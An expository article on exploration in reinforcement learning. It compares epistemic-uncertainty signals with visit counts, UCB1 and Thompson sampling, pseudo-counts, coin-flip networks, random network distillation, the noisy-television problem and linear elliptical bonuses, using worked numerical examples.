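# Epistemic Uncertainty as an Exploration Signal in Reinforcement Learning, Compared with Visit Counts and Bandit Bonuses

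## The exploration problem and the main ways to approach it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow, without being given the correct answers. Its data come from its own choices, so it can't find out what an action is worth without trying it. But trying an unfamiliar action may bring less reward than a familiar one would have. This conflict is called the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

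An exploration method determines which unfamiliar actions an agent tries, and how many. Some methods choose at random. Others use a signal, which can be a count of how often the agent has tried each action, a margin of error from the statistics of bandit problems, or an estimate of how uncertain the agent is about each action's value.

### A small example

As an example, suppose an agent repeatedly visits an arcade with two rooms. Each visit starts in the front room, where the agent can either play a machine that gives one token on 50% of plays or walk through a door, which gives nothing. The second room has a machine that gives one token on 80% of plays. Playing either machine ends the visit.

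The rooms are the *states*, playing and walking are the *actions*, and the tokens are the *rewards*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each state. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Discounting multiplies a reward by a fraction, say 0.9, for each step it is delayed. Playing in the front room then has a Q-value of 0.5. Walking through the door has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if the policy plays in the next room, so the best policy is to walk through the door and play there. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) gives the general definitions, which assume that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

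*Regret* is the total reward an agent loses compared with always acting optimally. An agent that never tries the door loses 0.22 per visit, or 22 after a hundred visits. One that switches to the door after ten visits loses 2.2 in total. The agent cannot calculate its own regret, because that requires knowing the best policy, but experimenters use regret to evaluate agents. A regret curve that flattens early means that the agent wasted few trials.

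If the agent cannot leave the front room and the room has several machines, the task has only one state and becomes a *multi-armed bandit*. The name comes from an old nickname for slot machines, and each machine is an "arm". Most ideas about exploration started with this problem.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the agent knows that machine A pays a token half the time. The factory set machine B to pay either every time or never, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. Both machines therefore offer the agent a 50% chance of a token on the next play.

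The agent's uncertainty about A is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome and remains however much data the agent gathers. Its uncertainty about B is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of data, which a single play would supply. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

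Over ten plays, staying with A earns 5 tokens on average. Trying B first, and then keeping whichever machine is better, earns 10 if B pays and 4.5 if it does not, an average of 7.25. A *marginal* prediction, which forecasts one play at a time, gives the agent no reason to start with B. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coins of this sort to show that the difference between them appears only in a *joint* prediction, which assigns a probability to several outcomes together. The probability of winning two plays out of two is 0.25 on A and 0.5 on B.

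Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A common measure of the epistemic part is the entropy of the prediction minus the average entropy that would remain if we knew how the machine works. The prediction for each machine has one bit of entropy. Knowing A's mechanism would remove none of it, so A's epistemic part is zero, while knowing B's would remove all of it, so B's epistemic part is one bit.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities, and that the entropy difference above can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty further data will remove. They propose measuring uncertainty as the loss that the agent expects from the decision at hand, even when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. Variance and entropy are special cases of this measure, for different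 losses.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would reduce, because the effect depends on which data are added. A million plays of A do not reduce the uncertainty about B, which a single play of B would resolve. Young proves this for a construction with the same structure and shows that if only a small share η of the data comes from the informative source, the number of samples needed grows as 1/η. This is a problem for the definition in ordinary prediction, where the stream of data is fixed. It is less of a problem in exploration, where the agent chooses where its next data come from, and the definition still holds if "more data" means data from the informative source.

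### Dithering

The simplest agent is greedy. It always takes the action with the highest estimated reward so far, so it can get stuck on an inferior one. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulate three machines with payout rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst machine happens to pay on its first two plays, the greedy agent tends to stay with it because its estimates for the other two are still at the starting value of 0.5.

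*Dithering* adds random deviations to the greedy choice. The best-known form is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any action at random. These deviations aren't aimed at learning anything in particular, and an example from Russo and colleagues shows why this is wasteful. An agent has played arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 wins, and arm 3 only five times, with 2 wins. Arm 2 is almost certainly worse than arm 1, while arm 3 might well be better. With ε = 0.1, epsilon-greedy plays arms 2 and 3 once each in thirty rounds on average, so half of its exploration away from arm 1 goes to arm 2, where there is nothing useful left to learn.

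Following Sebastian Thrun's 1992 classification, Amin and colleagues call such methods *undirected* exploration. *Directed* methods use what the agent has recorded about its own learning. UCB1 and Thompson sampling are the standard directed rules for bandits.

### UCB1

An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) is an estimate plus a margin that the true value is unlikely to exceed. The agent picks the action with the highest bound, so an arm can win a trial by looking good or by being poorly known. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the version that became the reference point, UCB1. After playing every arm once, the agent computes for each arm

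mean reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of plays so far on all arms together and n is the number on this arm. At t = 100, an arm with 3 plays gets a bonus of about 1.75, and an arm with 97 plays gets about 0.31.

The square root in the UCB1 bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of n independent plays falls short of the true mean by a or more is at most e^(−2na²). Setting a to the UCB1 bonus makes this bound t⁻⁴, or one in a hundred million at t = 100. Because ln t grows slowly but without limit, the bonus of a neglected arm keeps rising until UCB1 plays that arm again.

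In Russo and colleagues' three-armed case, the bounds are about 0.72 for arm 1, 0.52 for arm 2 and 2.14 for arm 3. UCB1 plays arm 3, and would keep playing it for roughly 140 rounds if its average stayed at 0.4. The bound of 2.14 is far above 1, the highest possible payout rate. The margins are wide because the inequality holds for any reward distribution in the range.

### Thompson sampling

The other rule is much older. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for assigning patients to treatments in medical trials. The agent keeps a *posterior*, the probability distribution over the unknown quantities given the data. Each round, it draws one set of payout rates from the posterior and acts as if they were the true rates. So the probability that the agent plays an arm equals the probability, under its current posterior, that the arm is the best.

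When each arm either pays out or does not, the agent's beliefs are easy to update. The belief about each arm is a beta distribution with parameters α and β, both starting at 1 if the agent considers all payout rates equally likely. A win adds one to α and a loss adds one to β. Russo and colleagues report that Thompson sampling picks the three arms in their example with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it correctly ignores arm 2 while still exploring arm 3.

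To compare UCB1 with Thompson sampling, we can return to machines A and B. Suppose that B never pays, and that A pays on its first play but not on the next two. Neither rule has any advance information about the machines. UCB1 chooses the plays, and the last column gives the probability that Thompson sampling would choose B from the same record.

| Record so far | UCB1 bound for A | UCB1 bound for B | UCB1 plays | Thompson sampling's chance of playing B |
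|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 win in 1, B 0 in 1 | 2.18 | 1.18 | A | 0.17 |
| A 1 win in 2, B 0 in 1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | A | 0.30 |
| A 1 win in 3, B 0 in 1 | 1.29 | 1.67 | B | 0.40 |
| A 1 win in 3, B 0 in 2 | 1.37 | 1.27 | A | 0.29 |

Both signals move the same way. The case for B strengthens while A disappoints and weakens once B has failed again.

If the Thompson sampler is told what the factory did, its draw for A is always 0.5 and its draw for B starts out as 1 or 0 with even odds, so it tries B within a couple of rounds on average. If B loses, it never tries B again. Its expected regret is half a token in total, however long it plays. UCB1 can't use this information because it works only from averages and counts, and it would keep returning to B at growing intervals. The gap widens with more machines. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper from DeepMind,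 considers many ordinary fifty-fifty machines and a single all-or-nothing one. Exact Thompson sampling still has a fixed regret there, while an agent that relies on marginal predictions finds the all-or-nothing machine only by luck, and its regret grows with the number of machines.

Neither rule is strictly optimal. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that neither comes from dynamic programming, the standard method for computing optimal decisions over time. An optimal agent would consider every possible future observation before each action. In reinforcement learning, the computation this requires grows exponentially, so researchers use heuristics and try to prove bounds on their regret.

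### When information lies several steps away

In a bandit, an action brings a reward and some information, and the next round starts from the same state. In reinforcement learning, an action also moves the agent to a new state. The door in the arcade gave no reward, and an agent could learn everything about the door itself without learning what was behind it.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test problem for exploration that is now usually called DeepSea. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold a treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. The agent reaches the chest only if it moves right at every step, and each step right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N.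 The agent must also learn which of its two actions moves it right in each cell.

An agent that moves at random opens the chest once in 2^N episodes on average, or about once in a quadrillion for N = 50. Adding random actions to a greedy policy is no better, because the greedy policy avoids the small penalty for moving right. A bandit rule applied one step at a time also fails. Once the agent knows which action is which in the first cell, moving right again brings neither reward nor immediate information, so the rule no longer selects it.

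*Deep exploration* works here by planning several steps ahead to reach something informative. An agent that assumes there is a treasure until it sees otherwise heads right whenever it knows how, and solves the problem within N episodes. Thompson sampling also works if the agent draws a whole Q-function before each episode and follows it to the end. Half of the draws contain a treasure, so the expected learning time is at most 2N episodes.

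In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent learns the full distribution of returns that might follow an action. Osband and colleagues warn that this distribution describes random outcomes and does not shrink to a point as data accumulate. Exploration needs a distribution over what the true Q-value might be, which does shrink with more data.

### Which question the evidence has to answer

DeepSea shows that directed exploration can take exponentially fewer episodes than dithering. It does not show that a better estimate of what the agent does not know lets it learn from fewer trials. An optimistic agent solves the grid in N episodes with hardly any estimate, by assuming the best about whatever it has not seen.

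On plain bandits, the answer to the first question is less clear than DeepSea suggests. With a constant ε, regret grows in proportion to the number of plays. But Auer and colleagues tested a version in which ε shrinks over time, on seven problems with two or ten machines, and it was almost always the best method when optimally tuned. This tuning was generous, because the rule was given the true gap between the best and second-best machines, and another setting was searched for separately on each problem. Without good tuning, its performance fell off quickly. It also did worse on some problems with many inferior machines, because it spreads its random plays evenly over them.

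The same experiments give an early hint about the second question. Auer and colleagues replaced the UCB1 bonus with one that accounts for how much each arm's payouts vary, and the new rule did substantially better in nearly all of their tests. Both rules use directed exploration and differ only in the bonus. However, the new bonus is also much smaller for every arm (at t = 100, an arm with 3 plays gets about 0.62 instead of 1.75), so some of the gain may come from exploring less.

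Most research on uncertainty estimates has difficulty isolating how much the estimates themselves help. When an agent with an elaborate model of its own uncertainty outscores epsilon-greedy, researchers credit the model, though a simple visit count might have done as well. A better test compares two agents that both direct their exploration, receive the same number of trials and equally careful tuning, and differ only in how well they estimate their uncertainty.

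## Visit counts and novelty bonuses in large state spaces

In a bandit, UCB1 uses the number of times the agent has played each arm to calculate a margin. With many states, the agent also has to plan a route to the states it has rarely visited. Algorithms usually encourage this by treating the margin as an extra reward, called an *exploration bonus*.

### The count bonus in small problems

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved that an algorithm of this kind, MBIE-EB, learns efficiently. The agent keeps a table of N(s, a), the number of times it has taken action a in state s, together with the average reward and the next states that followed. It then computes a Q-function from the table:

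Q(s, a) = average reward + β/√N(s, a) + γ × (average value of the best action in the next state)

Here γ is the discount factor and β is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose that β is 0.5 and our agent in the arcade has played the front machine 25 times, winning half a token on average. It has walked through the door once and lost on the second machine. The front machine has a value of 0.5 + 0.5/√25 = 0.6. The door's own bonus is only 0.5, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would stay in the front room. MBIE-EB also adds the discounted bonus of the machine behind the door, 0.9 × 0.5, which brings the door's value to 0.95. The agent would give up on the door only after losing its first three plays there, which has a probability of 0.8%.

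The square root comes from the same statistics as the UCB1 bonus. The typical error of an average of n independent rewards shrinks as 1/√n, and so does the error in the estimated probabilities of the next states, so one bonus can cover both. A bonus that shrinks faster can be too small. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus is at most β/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in the sense that Strehl and Littman use. For example, after 100 plays of a machine that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, the average is typically off by 0.05, but 1/N is only 0.01, so the bonus can't offset an unlucky run of rewards.

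Strehl and Littman's guarantee limits the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one. With high probability, this number is at most polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ). *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Narayanan S. et al., 2017) gives the bound as |S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶), leaving out constants and logarithms. With a discount factor of 0.99, the (1 − γ)⁶ term alone contributes a factor of a trillion, so the bound is little help in predicting how long learning takes in practice. It does rule out the exponential growth that occurs with dithering on DeepSea.

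### When states hardly ever repeat

A table of counts is useful only if the agent returns to the same states. In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. Every crossing looks like the same event to a person, but the cars are in different positions each time, so the screens differ and they are separate states in the table.

Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, describes why visit counts fail in large state spaces. The agent sees only a small part of the state space during training, so nearly every state keeps a count of zero and gets the same bonus. A screen that differs from a familiar one by a single pixel gets as large a bonus as a room the agent has never entered. The agent needs a count for each state that also rises when it visits similar states.

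### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues obtain such a count from a *density model*, which assigns a probability to each state based on the states seen so far. Visiting a state raises its probability sharply if it is a new kind of state and hardly at all if it is familiar, so the size of the rise indicates how often the agent has seen similar states.

Let ρ be the probability of a state before one more visit and ρ′ its probability afterwards. If the model were a simple frequency table, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of visits to all states. Bellemare and colleagues treat N and n as unknowns and solve the two equations:

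N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

This N is the *pseudo-count*. The *prediction gain* is the rise in log probability, ln ρ′ − ln ρ. When ρ′ is tiny, as it is for a whole game screen, the formula reduces to N ≈ 1/(e^(prediction gain) − 1). A state whose probability doubles after one visit has a pseudo-count of about 1, and a state whose probability rises by 1% has a pseudo-count of about 100.

We can test the exact formula on a small density model from Martin and colleagues. Each state has three yes-or-no features, and the agent has seen only the state (0, 1, 0), three times. The model treats the features as independent and estimates the probability of each feature value as (times seen + ½)/(steps + 1). The first feature has never been 1, so the probability of that value is 0.5/4, or 1/8. The unvisited state (1, 1, 0) then has a probability of 1/8 × 7/8 × 7/8, about 0.096. One visit would raise it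 to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243, so the pseudo-count is 0.096 × 0.757 / 0.147, about 0.49.

| State | True count | ρ | ρ′ | Pseudo-count | Bonus 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.670 | 0.729 | 3.07 | 0.57 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.096 | 0.243 | 0.49 | 1.43 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.08 | 3.63 |

The familiar state gets almost exactly its true count. The agent has seen neither of the other two states, but (1, 1, 0) gets a smaller bonus than (1, 0, 1) because it shares two features with the familiar state, while (1, 0, 1) shares none.

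Bellemare and colleagues checked their pseudo-counts on Freeway with a simple density model of the pixels. The chicken waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for the next 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings. However, the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts (1,285 for the top of the screen and about 140,000 for the starting position), and the ratio between the two pseudo-counts was also wrong. The wrong ratio is the more serious error because it changes where the agent goes, while β can compensate for a wrong overall scale.

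Density models also have restrictions, listed in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023). Their probabilities must add up to one, which excludes many powerful models. Seeing a state again must never lower its probability. The agent must update the model exactly once per visit, so the model can't train on batches of stored data, as neural networks usually do.

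### Coin-flip networks

Lobel and colleagues avoid density models by turning counting into an ordinary prediction task. Each time the agent visits a state, it flips a coin and stores the state with the result, +1 or −1, as its label. It then trains a neural network to predict the label from the state by minimising the squared error. Because the labels are random, the network minimises this error for a state with n visits by outputting the average of its n labels.

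After one visit the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After two visits the average is +1 or −1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so its square averages ½. After n visits, the square of the average is 1/n² times the sum of all products xᵢxⱼ, where x₁ to xₙ are the labels. Each of the n products of a label with itself equals 1. The product of two different labels is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages zero. The expected square is therefore n/n² = 1/n, and its square root gives a bonus of about 1/√n.

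A single coin gives a very noisy estimate, so Lobel and colleagues flip 20 coins at each visit, train the network on all 20 labels and average the squares of its 20 outputs. Their variance formula implies that the bonus for a frequently visited state would still typically be off by about 16%, even if the network learned every average perfectly. They also prove that no other labels with mean 0 and variance 1 give a less noisy estimate.

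A trained network tends to output values near zero for inputs unlike its training data, which here would mean a very high count for an unvisited state. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding a *randomised prior function*, a fixed random network whose outputs they scale so that a new state starts with a count of about 1. To check that the prior alone was not producing the bonuses, they replaced every label with zero. States on their first visit still got a high bonus, but those with more visits got almost none, so the bonus's gradual decline comes from the coin-flip labels.

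### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND) computes a novelty bonus without counting visits. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) use two neural networks, a target and a predictor, that both take the current observation as input. The target's weights are random and never change. The agent trains the predictor to reproduce the target's output on the observations it has encountered. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, which tends to be large for observations unlike those in the training data.

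They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, training the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of it. In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly everywhere, which would remove the bonus even from places the agent has never seen, but ordinary training did not generalise that far.

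RND needs no density model and works with batches, but its bonus has no natural unit. Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of past bonus returns to keep its scale stable. How fast the bonus falls with repeated visits depends on the details of network training, and no formula links it to the visit count N.

### How closely the bonuses follow true counts

Lobel and colleagues compared the bonuses with true visit counts on a 42 × 42 grid. The agents received only images of the grid, while the experimenters recorded the actual visits. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip bonus closely followed 1/√N. RND's bonuses followed the general trend but varied widely among states with the same count, and they fell faster than 1/√N for often-visited states. PixelCNN, a neural density model used for pseudo-counts, did worst, giving about the same bonus to states visited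 once and states visited 25 times.

In this test, each agent's bonus also influenced which states it visited. Lobel and colleagues avoided this in a second test, on a simulated taxi task, by collecting all the data with random actions. The coin-flip bonus was again the most accurate, both on a small version of the task with about 900 visited states and on a larger one with about 6,500.

The coin-flip agent and the RND agent learned about equally well on the grid, even though the coin-flip agent had better counts. This may be because the grid is deterministic, so a single visit reveals everything about a move and how fast the bonus declines afterwards matters little. When Lobel and colleagues replaced some of the agents' actions with random ones, the coin-flip agent gained a clearer advantage. This fits the theory, since the 1/√N bonus is designed for outcomes that take many visits to average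 out. But the two bonuses also differ in scale and in how fast they decline, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage came from accuracy.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) changes RND so that its bonus declines more like a count-based bonus. At each visit, the predictor is trained on a new random draw from a normal distribution with a fixed mean and standard deviation σ, instead of on a fixed target output. The bonus is the squared distance between the predictor's output and that mean. After n visits, the best possible prediction is the average of the n draws, and its squared distance from the mean is σ²/n on average. When σ is near zero, the method becomes ordinary RND.

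This is close to a coin-flip network with normally distributed labels instead of coin flips. In a small numerical test, Fang and colleagues found that RND gave very different bonuses to states with equal counts, while their estimate stayed near 1/n. In their analysis, the bonus is at most σ²/n plus a term for the gap between the actual predictor and the best one, so the count-like decline still depends on how well training goes. The bonus also shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n, and Kolter and Ng showed that 1/n is too fast for a PAC-MDP guarantee.

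### The noisy-television problem

The bonuses described so far depend on what the agent observes now. Another family of methods, often called curiosity, trains a model to predict the next observation and uses the model's error as the bonus. Where outcomes are predictable, this error falls with experience, much as a count bonus does. But in front of a television that shows random images, the error stays high, so the agent has an incentive to keep watching. In this situation, known as the *noisy-television problem*, the bonus measures aleatoric uncertainty instead of the epistemic uncertainty it is meant to measure.

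*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the last one. The agent never found the reward without the bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time with the bonus. Adding a television and an action that changed the channel slowed learning drastically, although some runs still succeeded eventually.

The problem can also arise without a television. Burda and colleagues changed RND so that the predictor had to predict the target's output for the *next* observation, and kept the rest of the agent the same. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the changed agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game was set to repeat the previous action at random, so the predictor could never reliably predict whether one more step would take the agent across the boundary.

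Counts, coin-flip networks and ordinary RND avoid this problem because they do not predict what comes next. If a coin toss leads to one of two rooms, the agent soon becomes familiar with both, and the bonus for each room falls even though the toss remains unpredictable. Coin-flip networks do train on random labels, but the method is designed to average out that randomness.

This protection depends on the observations repeating. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) says that a bonus can be immune to a television that switches between a few preset images and still be trapped forever by one that keeps showing new images. A table of counts has this weakness, since every new image starts with a count of zero. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that a count-based bonus reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, but that counting is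 not feasible in many environments with a large number of unique states.

The pseudo-count bonus for noise can shrink if the density model learns what noise looks like, but this may take a long time. Suppose a model treats M black-or-white pixels as independent, like the features in the example above. After a large number n of frames of pure static, the pseudo-count of the next frame is roughly n/M. On a screen of 84 × 84 pixels, the pseudo-count rises by one for about every 7,000 frames of static.

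RND is also vulnerable to noise in the observations themselves. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested several bonuses on a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and measured the share each agent visited. When they added a control that could freeze the car and replace the observation with random numbers, RND's coverage fell from 46% to 28%. The coverage of an ensemble, which rewards disagreement between several prediction models, fell from 91% to 61%. These drops somewhat overstate the attraction of noise, because an agent that used the control by chance also lost time while the car stood still.

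One early remedy was to predict only the features of the next observation that help identify which action the agent took. This filters out a television that runs by itself, but fails if the agent has the remote control, because the images then depend on its actions. In Hou and colleagues' test, coverage with this method fell from 91% to 13%.

The first proposed solution, from 1991, rewards *learning progress*, the reduction in prediction error over time. Random images bring no lasting reduction, so the bonus for them doesn't last. In Hou and colleagues' version, a second network estimates the error before the latest round of training, and the bonus is the difference between that estimate and the current error. With the noise, its coverage of the state space fell from 77% to 67%, the smallest drop of the seven methods they tested. Without the noise, four of the other six methods covered more.

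## Where epistemic uncertainty agrees with counts and where it departs from them

In the simplest bandits, a visit count and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty contain the same information. They differ when actions are related, when some actions are noisier than others, or when actions can reveal information the agent has no use for.

### When the count is enough

Suppose an arm has an unknown mean reward, and each play returns that mean plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. Before the first play, the agent's belief about the mean is a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The precision of a belief is one divided by its variance, and here the precisions of the prior and of each play simply add up. After n plays the precision is 1 + n, so the posterior standard deviation is

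1/√(1 + n)

An arm's epistemic uncertainty is 0.5 after 3 plays and 0.1 after 99. It always falls as the arm is played more, so the most uncertain arm is also the least played. After n plays, the uncertainty is 1/√(n + 1), which is nearly the 1/√N bonus of MBIE-EB, with the prior acting as one extra play.

If the noise has variance σ² and the prior has variance λ, the deviation becomes 1/√(1/λ + n/σ²). Counts and uncertainty still rank the arms alike as long as all arms share the same σ² and λ. With other reward distributions, the two rankings may differ even if all arms start with the same prior. For example, if an arm either pays out or does not, and the agent starts with a uniform belief about its payout rate, the deviation after ten plays is 0.14 if the arm paid out five times and 0.08 if it never paid out.

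### Actions that share features

So far, the agent has learned nothing about the other arms from playing one. Now suppose that each arm has a vector φ of d numbers, called its *features*, and that its expected reward is φᵀθ, the sum of the features weighted by d unknown weights θ. By playing one arm, the agent then learns about every arm with overlapping features.

The agent keeps a matrix Λ. It starts as the identity matrix, which represents a prior variance of 1 for each weight, and the agent adds φφᵀ after each play. This is the same addition of precisions as before. With unit noise, the posterior covariance of the weights is Λ⁻¹, and the deviation of an action's expected reward is

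√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

Suppose the agent has played an action with features (1, 0) 99 times. Λ is then diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so Λ⁻¹ has entries 0.01 and 1. Three untried actions have features (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). A table of counts gives all three the same bonus, but their posterior deviations are √0.01 = 0.10, √(0.64 × 0.01 + 0.36) = 0.61 and √1 = 1.00.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction φ. Here that number is 100, 2.7 and 1, with the prior again counting as one sample. If every action has its own feature, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for the others, Λ holds 1 + n for each action and the deviation is again 1/√(1 + n). Using plain counts is therefore equivalent to using a linear model in which the actions share no features.

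Researchers call this bonus *elliptical* because the feature vectors that receive the same bonus form an ellipse. The best-known bandit algorithm that uses it is LinUCB. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) developed it for choosing stories on Yahoo's front page. LinUCB picks the story with the highest φᵀθ̂ + α√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights and α scales the bonus. On recorded traffic of over 33 million events, it earned 12.5% more clicks than a bandit algorithm without features. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the bonus, because LinUCB also adapted its click estimates to each reader.

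The bonus needs little compute, since updating Λ⁻¹ after a play takes on the order of d² operations. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) computes the bonus from a language model's internal activations, reduced to 512 numbers.

### The 1/ε^d argument

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) argues that the gap between counting and linear learning grows exponentially with the number of features. In its example, each action is a point in d-dimensional space, and the reward is linear in the point's coordinates, with unit noise. We can take the actions to be all points within a distance of 1 from the origin.

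The argument assumes that a counting agent credits a measurement only to actions within a small distance ε. The agent must therefore measure within ε of every action before none is unfamiliar. A ball of radius ε fills a fraction ε^d of the space, so this takes at least 1/ε^d measurements. With ε = 0.1, that is 100 measurements for two features and ten billion for ten.

A linear agent has only d weights to learn. Measurements in d independent directions involve all the weights, so the agent can then predict the reward of any action, even one far from those it has tried. Osband and colleagues conclude that about d measurements are enough, and that Thompson sampling with a linear model achieves this.

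The figure of d does not include the repeated plays that noise makes necessary. With ten features, the agent has to play each of ten perpendicular directions 99 times, or 990 plays in all, to bring the deviation of every action down to 0.1. The counting agent would also need to repeat each measurement about a hundred times, so the ratio between their numbers of plays hardly changes.

A more serious objection is that 1/ε^d is the number of measurements needed to use up the bonus everywhere, not to find the best action. An agent that combines a linear value estimate with a count bonus may identify the best action after a few hundred plays. The number of plays it then wastes on unfamiliar actions depends on the size of the bonus.

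Also, only one of the agents in the comparison can use the fact that rewards are linear. Martin and colleagues argue that states should count as similar only if they share the features that determine value, and they compute their pseudo-counts from those features. In their example above, the linear formula gives a deviation of 0.50 for the familiar state (0, 1, 0), and 1.12 and 1.41 for the unvisited states (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The pseudo-count bonuses rank the three states in the same order.

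The two measures still disagree about some states and actions. The state (0, 0, 0) gets a pseudo-count bonus of 1.43 because its second feature has a new value, but a linear agent has no uncertainty about the state's expected reward, which is zero whatever the weights are. In the two-feature example, an action with features (−1, 0) lies far from everything the agent has tried, so a density model would rate it as highly novel. But its expected reward is the negative of the familiar action's, so its posterior deviation is only 0.10.

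### When the generalisation is wrong

The linear agent saves measurements by not trying actions whose rewards it can already predict, but it can miss a better action if those predictions are wrong. In the two-feature example, suppose the familiar action has an average reward of 0.5 and the untried action with the same features has an average reward of 0.9. A linear agent gives both the same estimate and could not tell them apart even after playing both. UCB1 would try the new action immediately because its count is zero.

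The linear agent's standard deviation, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), depends on the features of past actions but not on their rewards. Surprising rewards therefore do not increase it, and it shrinks at the same rate whether or not the linear model fits.

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, prove that any algorithm has this weakness if its regret after T plays is at most of order d√T on every linear problem. They start with a linear problem that has about √T actions. To keep its regret that low, the algorithm can play inferior actions only about √T times in total, so it plays at least one of them only a handful of times. They then raise the reward of that action until it is the best. Because the algorithm rarely plays the action, its data barely change, so it continues to play it rarely and its regret grows in proportion to T. The count-based UCB algorithm ignores features,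 so its regret stays of order √(NT) for N actions.

They also prove that a standard linear algorithm can fail with only two actions. Suppose an action with feature 1 loses one token per play, and an action with feature 2 loses half a token. The linear model has one weight, so it can only predict that the second action loses twice as much as the first. Playing either action produces a negative weight, so the agent wrongly prefers the first action, and more data make it more confident in that choice.

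A poor fit is harmless if it still ranks the best action first. If these two actions won 0.5 and 0.8 tokens instead, the linear model would predict the wrong amounts but still rank the better action first. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) proves that LinUCB has regret of order d√T on a class of such problems, even when the rewards are far from linear.

Small errors in a linear reward model can also cause large losses when there are many features. According to a summary of earlier results in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), if every reward is within ε of a linear function of d features, the best known regret over T plays is of order d√T + ε√d·T. With ε = 0.01 and 100 features, the second term allows a loss of about 0.1 on every play, however long the agent learns. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) traces this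 to the accuracy required. As *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) summarises the results, a polynomial number of samples is enough to get within about ε√d of the best policy, but not to reach an error close to ε.

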